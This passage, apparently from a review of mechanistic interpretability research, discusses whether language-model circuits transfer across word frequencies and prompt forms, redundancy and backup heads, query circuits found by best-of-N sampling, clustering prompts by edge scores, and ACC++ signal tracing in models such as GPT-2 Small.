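The last two columns are weak evidence that larger models develop special circuitry for rare words. In the 1.4B model, two circuits for the same word band overlapped only slightly more than two circuits for different bands, so most of the difference between circuits comes from repeating the search on new samples. The word band has a small additional effect, which was statistically reliable in every model.

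### Testing the edges that differ

To find out what the differing edges do, the researchers started with the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions. They added edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on the other conditions divided by the rise on the band itself. It is 100% if the edges help equally everywhere and 0% if they help only their own band. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Efficiency in the other models ranged from 81%, in the smallest, to 96%. Adding the same number of random edges to the 1.4B model's core raised accuracy by only 0.01.

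The paper defines the added edges as those found for one band only. But in all five models, the rise they produce on their own band equals the entire gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The researchers therefore seem to have added every edge in the band's circuit that is outside the core. If so, the experiment shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, but gives little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

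In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so the edges unique to one band added almost nothing. About nine in ten of these single-band edges also appeared in only one of the three samples for their band.

The universal core alone was much weaker, keeping 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 160M model and only 14% in the 1.4B model. The "shared core" that works therefore consists of edges found in most of the circuits, not just those found in all of them. Even these majority-shared edges differed somewhat between bands, with a Jaccard index of 0.656 in the 1.4B model. The universal core does contain many of the heads known to perform copying. In the 1B model, it includes every head the researchers classified as an induction head.

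Circuits had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. The researchers attribute it to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they set ablated values to zero. But zero ablation reduced accuracy in the three largest models to near chance, which left little room for any advantage. With mean values instead, transfer efficiency in the 1.4B model was only 66%, although the difference between bands was not statistically significant. The data therefore don't rule out some specialization.

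Transfer was also uneven. In the 1.4B model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words, which probably explains the difference.

### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

All these scores come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. Edge-level evaluation gives C and D the corrupted value of A's output. Source-level evaluation gives all three heads the clean value, so the circuit's score also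 reflects two connections it doesn't contain.

In the 1.4B model, the universal core scored 0.12 at the edge level and about 0.97 at the source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. The inflation was smallest in the 70M model, at 22 points. With source-level evaluation, an incomplete set of edges can look like a nearly complete circuit. Source-level evaluation also gives two circuits with the same components the same score, however different their edges are, so it can't show whether those differences matter.

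### Swapping internal states between bands

While transfer tests compare circuits, an interchange intervention tests the model's internal states by swapping a representation between two inputs to see whether it plays the same role in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. The swap succeeded if the model then output the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, swaps succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and success rates within and across bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

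These rates come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in the 160M and 410M models and a late one in the other two. By then, the model has largely finished computing the answer, so the swap may only move a finished answer from one prompt to the other. Two different mechanisms could pass this test if they write their answers in the same form. The result is therefore stronger evidence that common and rare words share an output format than that the model finds them in the same way.

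Word frequency did affect the timing of the computation. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for rare words and at 61% to 72% for common ones. They did not find the cause.

### A control with two known mechanisms

The transfer results are informative only if the procedure can detect separate mechanisms, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers broke the copying but not the table lookup, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

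In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Their accuracy on each other's prompts was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers, and their transfer efficiency was slightly negative.

The procedure can therefore separate two mechanisms that depend on different kinds of component. It may have more trouble with two mechanisms that share most of their heads, which could easily happen in a pretrained model. The control tested only structure and transfer, so it doesn't show that the interchange test can distinguish mechanisms.

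### Agreement between subject and verb

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using one sentence pattern with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Across the three bands they could match for word length, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band only in the 410M model, where it was 1.9 percentage points.

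Two of the copying results did not recur. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the imbalance in transfer reversed in four of the five models. Neither seems to be a general effect of word frequency. The result is compatible with the two groups of agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found, because those groups came from different sentence patterns.

The copying study had limited statistical power because it used three samples per condition, and the researchers recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so two bands' circuits would still transfer if they used the same edge at different positions. An edge can also carry different information on different prompts. Franco and colleagues found that the same IOI head uses different internal signals for different templates, so identical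 circuits may carry out different computations.

### Backup heads and counterweights

Redundancy helps explain why searches return different edges. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and either is enough. If removing A on one sample raises the divergence to just below ACDC's threshold, ACDC removes A, and B becomes necessary. On another sample, the divergence may be just above the threshold, so ACDC keeps A and can then remove B, which gives a different circuit for the same model.

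The backup heads in the IOI circuit are an example of redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured how much each layer's output added directly to the logit of the model's top answer, then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. If a layer adds 2.0 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6, later layers have made up for 1.4, or 70%. When they ablated attention in the middle layers, roughly 70% was restored.

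The compensation came from a later attention layer, which increased its contribution, and from late MLP blocks, which lowered the top answer's logit less than they normally do. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

A head that opposes the answer can make a model appear to have repaired itself. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair on IOI comes from "counterweights", heads that already oppose the name movers in the intact model. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and a counterweight subtracts a third of whatever they add, leaving 2. Halving the name movers' contribution to 1.5 also halves what the counterweight subtracts, from 1 to 0.5, leaving 1. The logit difference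 falls by 1 instead of 1.5, although no backup head has become active.

Other heads do seem to become more active. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 Small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. To find backups, they score each head u by

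growth(u) = effect of ablating u after removing the name movers − effect of ablating u in the intact model

A completely dormant backup has no effect in the intact model, so methods that score individual components in that model can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Its growth score is positive because it has an effect once the name movers are removed. A counterweight would tend to have a negative score, since it has less to oppose after the removal. Ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

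Kamath and colleagues suspect that the same kind of compensation explains their "Aunt Sally" result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they left a fuller test to later work.

Circuits may differ because the model has redundant pathways, because the search is noisy, or because several small subgraphs pass the same test even if the intact model doesn't use them as separate pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues found direct evidence for the last two. Showing that the model itself has several independent pathways would require ablating several circuits separately and together.

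### Many valid explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the usual tests when the network is small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, while another checks whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse.

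"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy in a small network trained to compute XOR. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, which assign logic gates such as AND and OR to its neurons. The paper also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that behaved exactly like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The explanation is therefore not identifiable, meaning the tests don't narrow the candidates down to one.

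When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models use their parts for many tasks, so counts from a network trained on one simple task may overstate the problem for them. Having several interpretations is a problem for anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses, but they may serve equally well for predicting or controlling its output.

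In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task, indirect object identification (IOI). They trained a selection of edges to solve IOI with every other edge set to zero, then trained a second selection with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Both ranked the correct name above the other name on every test prompt.

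Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that a circuit can pass a test of sufficiency without being unique. It doesn't establish their claim that these selections are alternative mechanisms in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which switch on only after an ablation. Each selection runs with almost the whole model switched off, and an optimizer that can choose among more than 32,000 edges may assemble a computation the intact model never performs. When they instead removed the first selection and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46% even though more than 90% of the second selection was still in place, so the second selection couldn't do the task in that setting.

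### Why frequency and sentence form can give different results

The transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found are compatible with the frequency study, because the two studies changed different things. Changing word frequency leaves the rule, the order of the prompt and the number of items the same. Adding a third person or an eighth box may require the model to keep track of more information or fetch it from elsewhere. But not every change of form prevents transfer. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten intervening words from the copying prompts, transfer efficiency in the 160M model was still 97%.

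The frequency study also gives a reason to be cautious about one-way failures. In the 1.4B model, circuits for common words scored 72% on rare ones, well below the 88% that circuits averaged on their own band. Under a test like that of Rai and colleagues, this would probably count as a one-way failure. But the other evidence suggests that the common-word circuits are smaller and lack some useful edges, not that they copy in a different way.

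*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives more direct evidence that computations can differ within entity binding. It distinguishes three ways to answer a question about a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". A positional mechanism finds the right pair by its place in the list. A lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the name in the question. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

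To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers replaced the final position's residual stream with one from another prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer. The other prompt asked what Ann loves, and its second pair was "Ann loves pie". The positional mechanism should then give "jam", the second item in the original list. The lexical mechanism should give "ale", which is paired with Ann in that list, and the reflexive mechanism should give "pie". The researchers also ran a separate test to check that "pie" wasn't the other prompt's finished answer.

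Gemma-2-2B uses the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms at the same time, and their balance shifts with position in the list. With lists of 20 groups of three items each, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the outputs in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. A model of all three together matched the language model's output distribution with 95% agreement.

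This may explain some of the transfer failures on entity binding, but it doesn't fit all of them neatly. Qwen's circuit for the first of eight boxes worked fairly well on the middle boxes and failed on the last, although the results for long lists suggest that the first and last are the most alike. The lists differed in length, so the two experiments don't settle whether this explains the failures.

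Interchanging activations can also reveal a computation shared across sentence forms. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that activations from an agreement circuit generally worked when inserted into sentences with a different template. Only activations from the simplest template failed to work in the others, though sentences with that template could use activations from the rest. An agreement circuit can therefore carry the same information across several sentence patterns, even though Wu and colleagues found two single-prompt circuits that did not transfer.

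### A three-step test for the same mechanism

Together, these experiments suggest a three-step test for whether two kinds of prompt use the same mechanism. The first step is to run each circuit on the other's prompts at the edge level and compare it with circuits from repeated searches on those prompts. The second is to keep only the edges the circuits share and check whether they are sufficient on both kinds of prompt. With many circuits, one can use the edges that most of them share. The third is to swap an intermediate state between the two kinds of prompt, before the model computes the answer, and check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

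| Transfer | Shared core is sufficient | Interchange succeeds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways | Yes | Yes | The same mechanism |
| Both ways | Yes | No | The same components carry different information |
| Both ways | No | Yes | Redundant routes produce the same intermediate result |
| Both ways | No | No | Each circuit is large enough to contain both mechanisms |
| One way | Either | Yes | One circuit contains extra steps, or the other is incomplete |
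| Neither way | No | Yes | Different routes produce the same intermediate result |
| Neither way | No | No | Different mechanisms |

When transfer works in only one direction, researchers should let the weaker circuit grow and test it again. If it begins to transfer, it was probably incomplete. If an interchange fails, the researchers may have swapped the wrong layer or position, so they should first confirm that the same swap works between two prompts of the same kind.

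The copying circuits come closest to passing all three steps, but their interchange test swapped states too late in the model to be decisive. The agreement circuits for common and rare words passed the first two steps but were not tested on the third. For IOI with names and with letters, Rai and colleagues found failures in both directions, but they did not test the shared edges alone or swap intermediate states. The model might use different mechanisms for these two kinds of prompts, or it might reach the same intermediate result by different routes.

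Passing all three steps is evidence that two kinds of prompt share a mechanism, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. In the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly. Choosing between such algorithms requires an intervention that would give a different result under each, like the swap that separates "jam", "ale" and "pie".

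## Circuits for single prompts and for groups of prompts

To test whether two kinds of prompt share a mechanism, researchers first have to decide which prompts belong to each kind. In the experiments so far, they did this by hand, writing templates or sorting words by frequency. Two methods avoid this decision and still use ordinary components and edges. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for a separate circuit for every prompt. Rai and colleagues use an algorithm to sort the prompts into groups, then find one circuit for each group.

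### Why scores from one prompt are noisy

A query circuit is a set of edges that reproduces the model's output on a single prompt. Running EAP-IG on that prompt alone and keeping the top-scoring edges is a poor way to find one. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, query circuits of 1,000 edges recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on their own prompts, while a task circuit of the same size recovered about 65% on the whole dataset. The results were worse on multiple-choice astronomy questions from the MMLU exam collection. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of them to beat edges picked at random.

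Wu and Barez give two reasons. One is that gradients are noisy, so an edge that carries irrelevant information can still have a large gradient on a particular prompt. Averaging over many prompts dilutes these edges' scores in a task circuit, but a circuit for one prompt is computed without that averaging.

The other reason is that EAP-IG scores each edge separately, although edges work in combination. This can badly distort a ranking, as the backup heads of the IOI circuit show. In *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), patching the name movers as a group lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while patching their backups lowered it by 0.74. When the researchers held samples of later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the effects became 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups, which reversed the ranking. The first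 ranking came from actual patching, averaged over many prompts, so neither better gradients nor more prompts would have corrected it. Wu and Barez likewise found that raising the number of EAP-IG steps, even to 1,000, did not improve query circuits.

### Normalised deviation faithfulness

The usual faithfulness ratio is also a poor guide on single prompts, because its denominator can be close to zero. Wu and Barez replace it with normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

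NDF(C) = 1 − min(|m(full) − m(C)| / |m(full) − m(corrupted)|, 1)

Here m(full) is the full model's result on the prompt, m(C) is the circuit's result on the same prompt, and m(corrupted) is the full model's result on the corrupted prompt. The score is 1 if the circuit's result equals the full model's. Overshooting and undershooting by the same amount lower the score equally, and it can't go below 0.

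The table shows three marketing questions from MMLU. The measure m is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

| Question | Full model | Full model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | Usual ratio | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

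On question 1, the model gives the correct option slightly less probability than the average wrong option, while the circuit gives it more. Because this is the opposite of the model's behaviour, the circuit explains nothing about the model's answer. NDF correctly scores the circuit zero, whereas the usual ratio is 2.15, which would mean that the circuit recovers the behaviour twice over.

NDF is essentially 1 minus the unfaithfulness measure U of Wu, Tonin and Cevher, with U capped at 1. The cap prevents one extreme prompt from dominating an average, but NDF still divides by the gap between the model's two results, which can be small. The circuit for question 1 misses by 0.14, which exceeds the gap of 0.12, so it scores 0. The same miss on question 3, where the gap is 0.43, would have scored 0.67. A low NDF can therefore mean that the circuit is bad or merely that the corruption had little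 effect.

### Choosing the best of ten circuits

Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes reproduced the model's output on the original prompt better than the prompt's own circuit did. Their method, best-of-N sampling, exploits this:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Run EAP-IG separately on the prompt and on each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size from the ten sets of scores.
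4. Run all ten on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

The scores still ignore interactions between edges, but the last step takes them into account because it runs each circuit as a whole.

The researchers tested the method on IOI, on addition and multiplication with two to five numbers, on nine subjects from MMLU, and on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the corrupted prompt keeps the options and replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit therefore has to explain how the question affects the choice, not how the model reads the options or produces a letter.

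On MMLU, Best-of-N circuits of 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits built from the prompt's own scores needed about 200,000 edges to match that. An NDF of 0.6 means that the circuit's result misses the model's by 40% of the gap between the original and corrupted prompts, not that the circuit answers 60% of the questions as the model does. Random circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 on these questions because even the corrupted prompt contains the options. Best-of-N sampling also beat single-prompt scoring on IOI, arithmetic and ARC. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits of 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the total, had an NDF of about 0.4.

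Averaging the ten sets of scores, which is how researchers reduce noise in task circuits, did no better than using the prompt alone. Wu and Barez suggest that the average lowers the rank of edges that are crucial only to the original wording. To save time, once they have the best circuits at several sizes, they build one of intermediate size by taking the next smaller circuit and adding the top edges of the next larger one. These interpolated circuits were more faithful than both the single-prompt and the averaged ones, but less faithful than those from a full search.

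### Better circuits or lucky ones

Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same prompt used to score them favours circuits that match the model by luck. NDF compares only one number, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher had warned that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence.

In one control, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on the astronomy questions until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges, so choosing edges at random isn't enough to find a good small circuit. But adding random noise to the prompt's own scores, or randomly replacing some of its circuit's edges, also produced some small faithful circuits when the researchers kept the best of several attempts. Paraphrases did better than either method. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from making several attempts near the original ranking, regardless of what the paraphrases mean.

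The chosen circuits also share many edges. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits: the task circuit, the prompt's own circuit and five from paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges, and another 23 were in all but the prompt's own circuit. This fits their view that scores from one prompt locate roughly the right region of the model but miss some edges that belong there.

A test that doesn't depend on NDF gives further support. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 Small strongly favoured a stereotyped pronoun, the researchers took the best and the worst of ten circuits by NDF. They used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in each circuit and set those features to zero in the model. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits with the best circuits and by 0.23 with the worst, so a higher NDF helped them find features that matter to the model's output. But the practical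 effect was small. Even the best circuits reduced the probability gap between "he" and "she" by only 0.063 from an initial 0.542.

Their test of necessity is less informative. When they ablated a query circuit, the rest of the model scored about as low as a random circuit. The same happened when they ablated the poor circuits from single-prompt scoring, so the test doesn't separate good circuits from bad ones.

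### Whether paraphrases bring back the template problem

If the model uses different edges for different wordings of a prompt, a paraphrase may yield a circuit that the model doesn't use for the original. Best-of-N sampling reduces this risk by testing every candidate circuit on the original prompt, so one that works only for a paraphrase will not be selected.

The paraphrases also stay close to the original. For IOI, they are nine other prompts from the same dataset, which differ mainly in their names and other words. For arithmetic, they use the same numbers in another order. For the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o rewrote the question but left the options unchanged. These paraphrases don't test whether the circuit would still apply to a prompt with a substantially different form, and Wu and Barez don't say that it would. The template problem returns only if someone treats the edges shared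 by ten such circuits as the mechanism behind the task in general.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, average gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt, keep the directions that recur across prompts, and rank heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit, and the method needed no corrupted prompts. But it treats differences between paraphrases as noise, so if the model processed two wordings by different routes, the average would hide this, just as an average over templates would.

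A circuit can be stable when a prompt's instructions are reworded and still depend on the prompt's layout. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that rated texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Circuits found with reworded instructions overlapped the original circuits about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably.

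### Grouping prompts by their edge scores

Rai and colleagues add one step to ordinary circuit discovery. Before averaging any scores, they divide the prompts into groups, and then run the usual method on each group. They call this workflow data-driven circuit discovery (DCD). Their version of it, DCD-Cluster, groups prompts whose edge scores look alike:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG. Each prompt now has a list with one number per edge.
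2. For each prompt, mark with a 1 the fewest edges that together hold 99% of the total absolute score, and mark the others with a 0.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Divide the prompts into K clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each prompt to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its prompts.
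5. Find one circuit for each cluster.

Suppose four edges have scores of 6, −3, 0.95 and 0.05 on a prompt. The first three account for 9.95 of the total absolute score of 10, so the prompt becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), which drops the minus sign. An edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half will therefore look the same on all of them, even though averaging hides exactly this kind of difference. Rai and colleagues report similar results when they skip the marking step.

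To choose K, they use the gap statistic, which asks whether the clusters are tighter than clusters in structureless data:

Gap(K) = average log W_K on random data − log W_K on the prompts

W_K measures how widely the points scatter within their clusters. The chosen K is the smallest for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) − s, where s allows for variation between the random datasets. For example, suppose the gaps for two, three and four clusters are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.83, and s is 0.05. Two clusters don't meet the condition, because 0.50 is less than 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Three clusters do, because 0.80 is more than 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78.

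This rule worked well enough on mixtures of several tasks but not within a task. On sets of prompts with two or three variants, it typically returned ten clusters. For those experiments, Rai and colleagues set K to the number of variants, which a researcher with unfamiliar prompts wouldn't know. They also searched only from K = 2 upwards, so the procedure can't show that one circuit is enough.

### How the clusters' circuits score

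On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from a single task in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, four of the seven clusters contained IOI prompts and three contained sequence completion prompts. The IOI circuits were faithful on IOI and scored near zero on almost all the sequence prompts, and the reverse was true of the sequence circuits. As a control, the researchers split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes. The circuits found on these random groups were faithful on both tasks, as expected for circuits found on mixed prompts.

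Differences within a task were harder to find. The researchers focused on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. The clusters largely separated the variants in all seven pairs, but the circuits' scores divided clearly in only four and weakly in a fifth. Random splits also produced a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random splits.

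In entity binding, the clusters matched some differences between prompts much more closely than others. In both Llama and Qwen, they perfectly separated prompts that label the boxes with letters from prompts that label them with colours. When only the position of the queried box varied, the clusters isolated only questions about the first and last boxes. In Qwen, one cluster consisted entirely of questions about the first of eight boxes, and 56 of the 58 prompts in another were about the last. Questions about the middle boxes were spread over the remaining clusters. The clusters did not separate prompts by whether commas or full stops were used between items.

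A clean division into clusters doesn't establish two mechanisms. In Llama, DCD-Cluster perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, yet the circuit for each transfers perfectly to the other's prompts. The clusters reflect a real difference in edge scores, but it doesn't affect how well the circuits work, much like the differences Bayat Makou and colleagues found between circuits for common and rare words.

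Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis that its prompts share a mechanism, and use the circuits' scores to test it. The three-step test for a shared mechanism would be stricter. Describing the prompts in more detail than a list of edges allows might also help. Franco and colleagues also sort circuits for single prompts into families, and they found that the families became clearer when they recorded which signals each edge carried.

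### What each kind of circuit says about the next prompt

Suppose a researcher has studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next prompt is "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person".

A query circuit for the first prompt can fit it closely, but it gives no evidence about the second. The researcher has to search again for that one. Wu and Barez's searches took about two minutes per question in a model with a billion parameters. Each search also requires a corrupted prompt and a single-token answer.

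A task circuit found from a mixture of prompts with names and prompts with letters is supposed to cover both kinds. Even if it does, the researcher won't know whether the model uses the same edges for both or the circuit contains a different set for each.

DCD-Cluster separates name prompts from letter prompts perfectly in GPT-2 Small, so the researcher gets one circuit for each group. On the letter prompts, the letter circuit scores 0.83 and the name circuit 0.56, so the benefit of clustering depends on choosing the right circuit. If a rule picks the letter circuit 70% of the time, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.75. A single task circuit that scored 0.75 on these prompts would do as well without a rule.

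Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to clusters. One option is to score the new prompt's edges and choose the cluster with the nearest centre. But scoring the edges is already most of the work of finding a query circuit, and some centre is always nearest, even for a prompt that belongs to none of the clusters. A rule based on the text, such as "use the letter circuit if the prompt labels people with letters", takes almost no effort to apply and gives a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. But to write such a rule, someone has to work out what the prompts in a cluster have in common, and then test the rule on wordings that were not used to form the clusters.

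## Subspaces: what a head reads, and not only which head is used

Two prompts can have circuits with identical edges that carry different information. In the IOI circuit, for example, an edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover may carry "avoid the first name" on one prompt and "avoid the second name" on another.

To see the difference, we have to look at which part of the residual stream the later head reads. In GPT-2 Small, the stream at each position is a vector of 768 numbers, but a head's QK half responds to only 64 directions in it. A subspace is the set of all vectors we can build from a chosen set of directions. Franco and colleagues define a signal as the part of a component's output that lies in a low-dimensional subspace and causes a later head to attend to a token. Their method, ACC++ (for attention-causal communication), traces signals through the model one prompt at a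 time.

### How ACC++ traces a signal

ACC++ starts with one head, a destination token d, and a source token s to which the head attends strongly. It splits the head's QK matrix using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each uₖ is a direction on the destination side, vₖ is its partner on the source side, and σₖ is the strength of the pairing. The attention score then becomes

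score(d, s) = Σₖ (x_dᵀ uₖ) σₖ (vₖᵀ x_s)

The head therefore compares the two tokens through 64 separate channels. The residual vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so ACC++ treats every pairing of an earlier component with a channel as a candidate signal. The layers before head 9.9 contain 117 heads and MLP blocks. Adding the token embedding makes 118 components, which gives about 7,500 candidates on the destination side.

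ACC++ ranks the candidates with integrated gradients, the averaging technique that EAP-IG also uses. It scales all the scores in the attention row up from zero to their actual values and follows the softmax weight on s along the way. If c_i(j) is what candidate i adds to the score of source j, and p_j(t) is the weight on source j at a fraction t of the path, then, apart from a constant,

importance(i) = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) [c_i(s) − Σⱼ p_j(t) c_i(j)] dt

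The bracketed term is what the candidate adds to s minus what it adds to the sources on average, so it is zero when the candidate adds the same amount to every source.

Finally, ACC++ removes the candidates in order of importance, recomputing the attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below k/n. Here n is the number of tokens the head could attend to, and k is a setting between 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose n is 10 and k is 2.5, so the threshold is 0.25, and the head attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.79. Candidates A, C and D add 2, 1 and 0.5 to Mary's score, while B adds 3 to the scores of all ten tokens. B adds the most to Mary's score but has zero importance because it raises every score equally. Removing A lowers the weight to 0.33, and removing C as well lowers it to 0.15, so ACC++ reports A and C.

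Removing candidates cumulatively also reveals redundant signals. If two candidates each add 3 to Mary's score, removing one leaves the weight at 0.69, so ACC++ removes the other too. If it tested each candidate alone against the same threshold, it would report neither.

ACC++ repeats the search on the source side, then moves upstream to explain the attention of each head that wrote a signal. The trace begins with the components that directly raise the answer's logit and ends when no attention remains to explain. It needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt, and takes 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 Small.

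The removals are calculations on one head's attention weights, so they don't show how the model's answer would change. Franco and colleagues tested that separately by ablating some of the selected signals on IOI. The ablations changed performance more than ablating random signals did, and left the residual vectors nearly unchanged.

### Smaller circuits, partly readable signals

The table compares the average graph size per prompt for ACC++ and ACC, an earlier version of the method. Each node is a component at a particular token, so one head can appear several times.

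| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than, Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

ACC chose components and channels separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, so its graphs included many components that the attention didn't depend on. The smaller graphs match the circuits from earlier studies about as well as ACC's did, and most signals in the smaller graphs use a single channel. A lower k still produces larger graphs. Franco and colleagues chose k by looking for a bend in the distribution of attention weights, but they have no general rule for setting it.

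To find out what the signals stand for, they searched 10,000 passages of ordinary text for the token pairs on which each signal from 100 IOI prompts was strongest. One language model wrote a short description of the 40 strongest examples. A second model was given 20 of these mixed with 20 random examples and judged which fitted the description. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted significantly more of the strong examples than of the random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

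This criterion is lenient. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, and guessing would give 0.50. For a Gemma signal with median accuracy and recall, the judge would accept 16 of the 20 strong examples but also 12 of the 20 random ones. Many descriptions are therefore probably too broad to predict when a signal will appear. The result also depends on the two language models, and no person checked the labels.

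### Two name orders in GPT-2 Small

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The indirect object comes first in one order ("Mary and John … John gave") and second in the other ("John and Mary … John gave"). They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly, represented each circuit as a set of edges labelled with their channels, and grouped the circuits by the Jaccard index between these sets.

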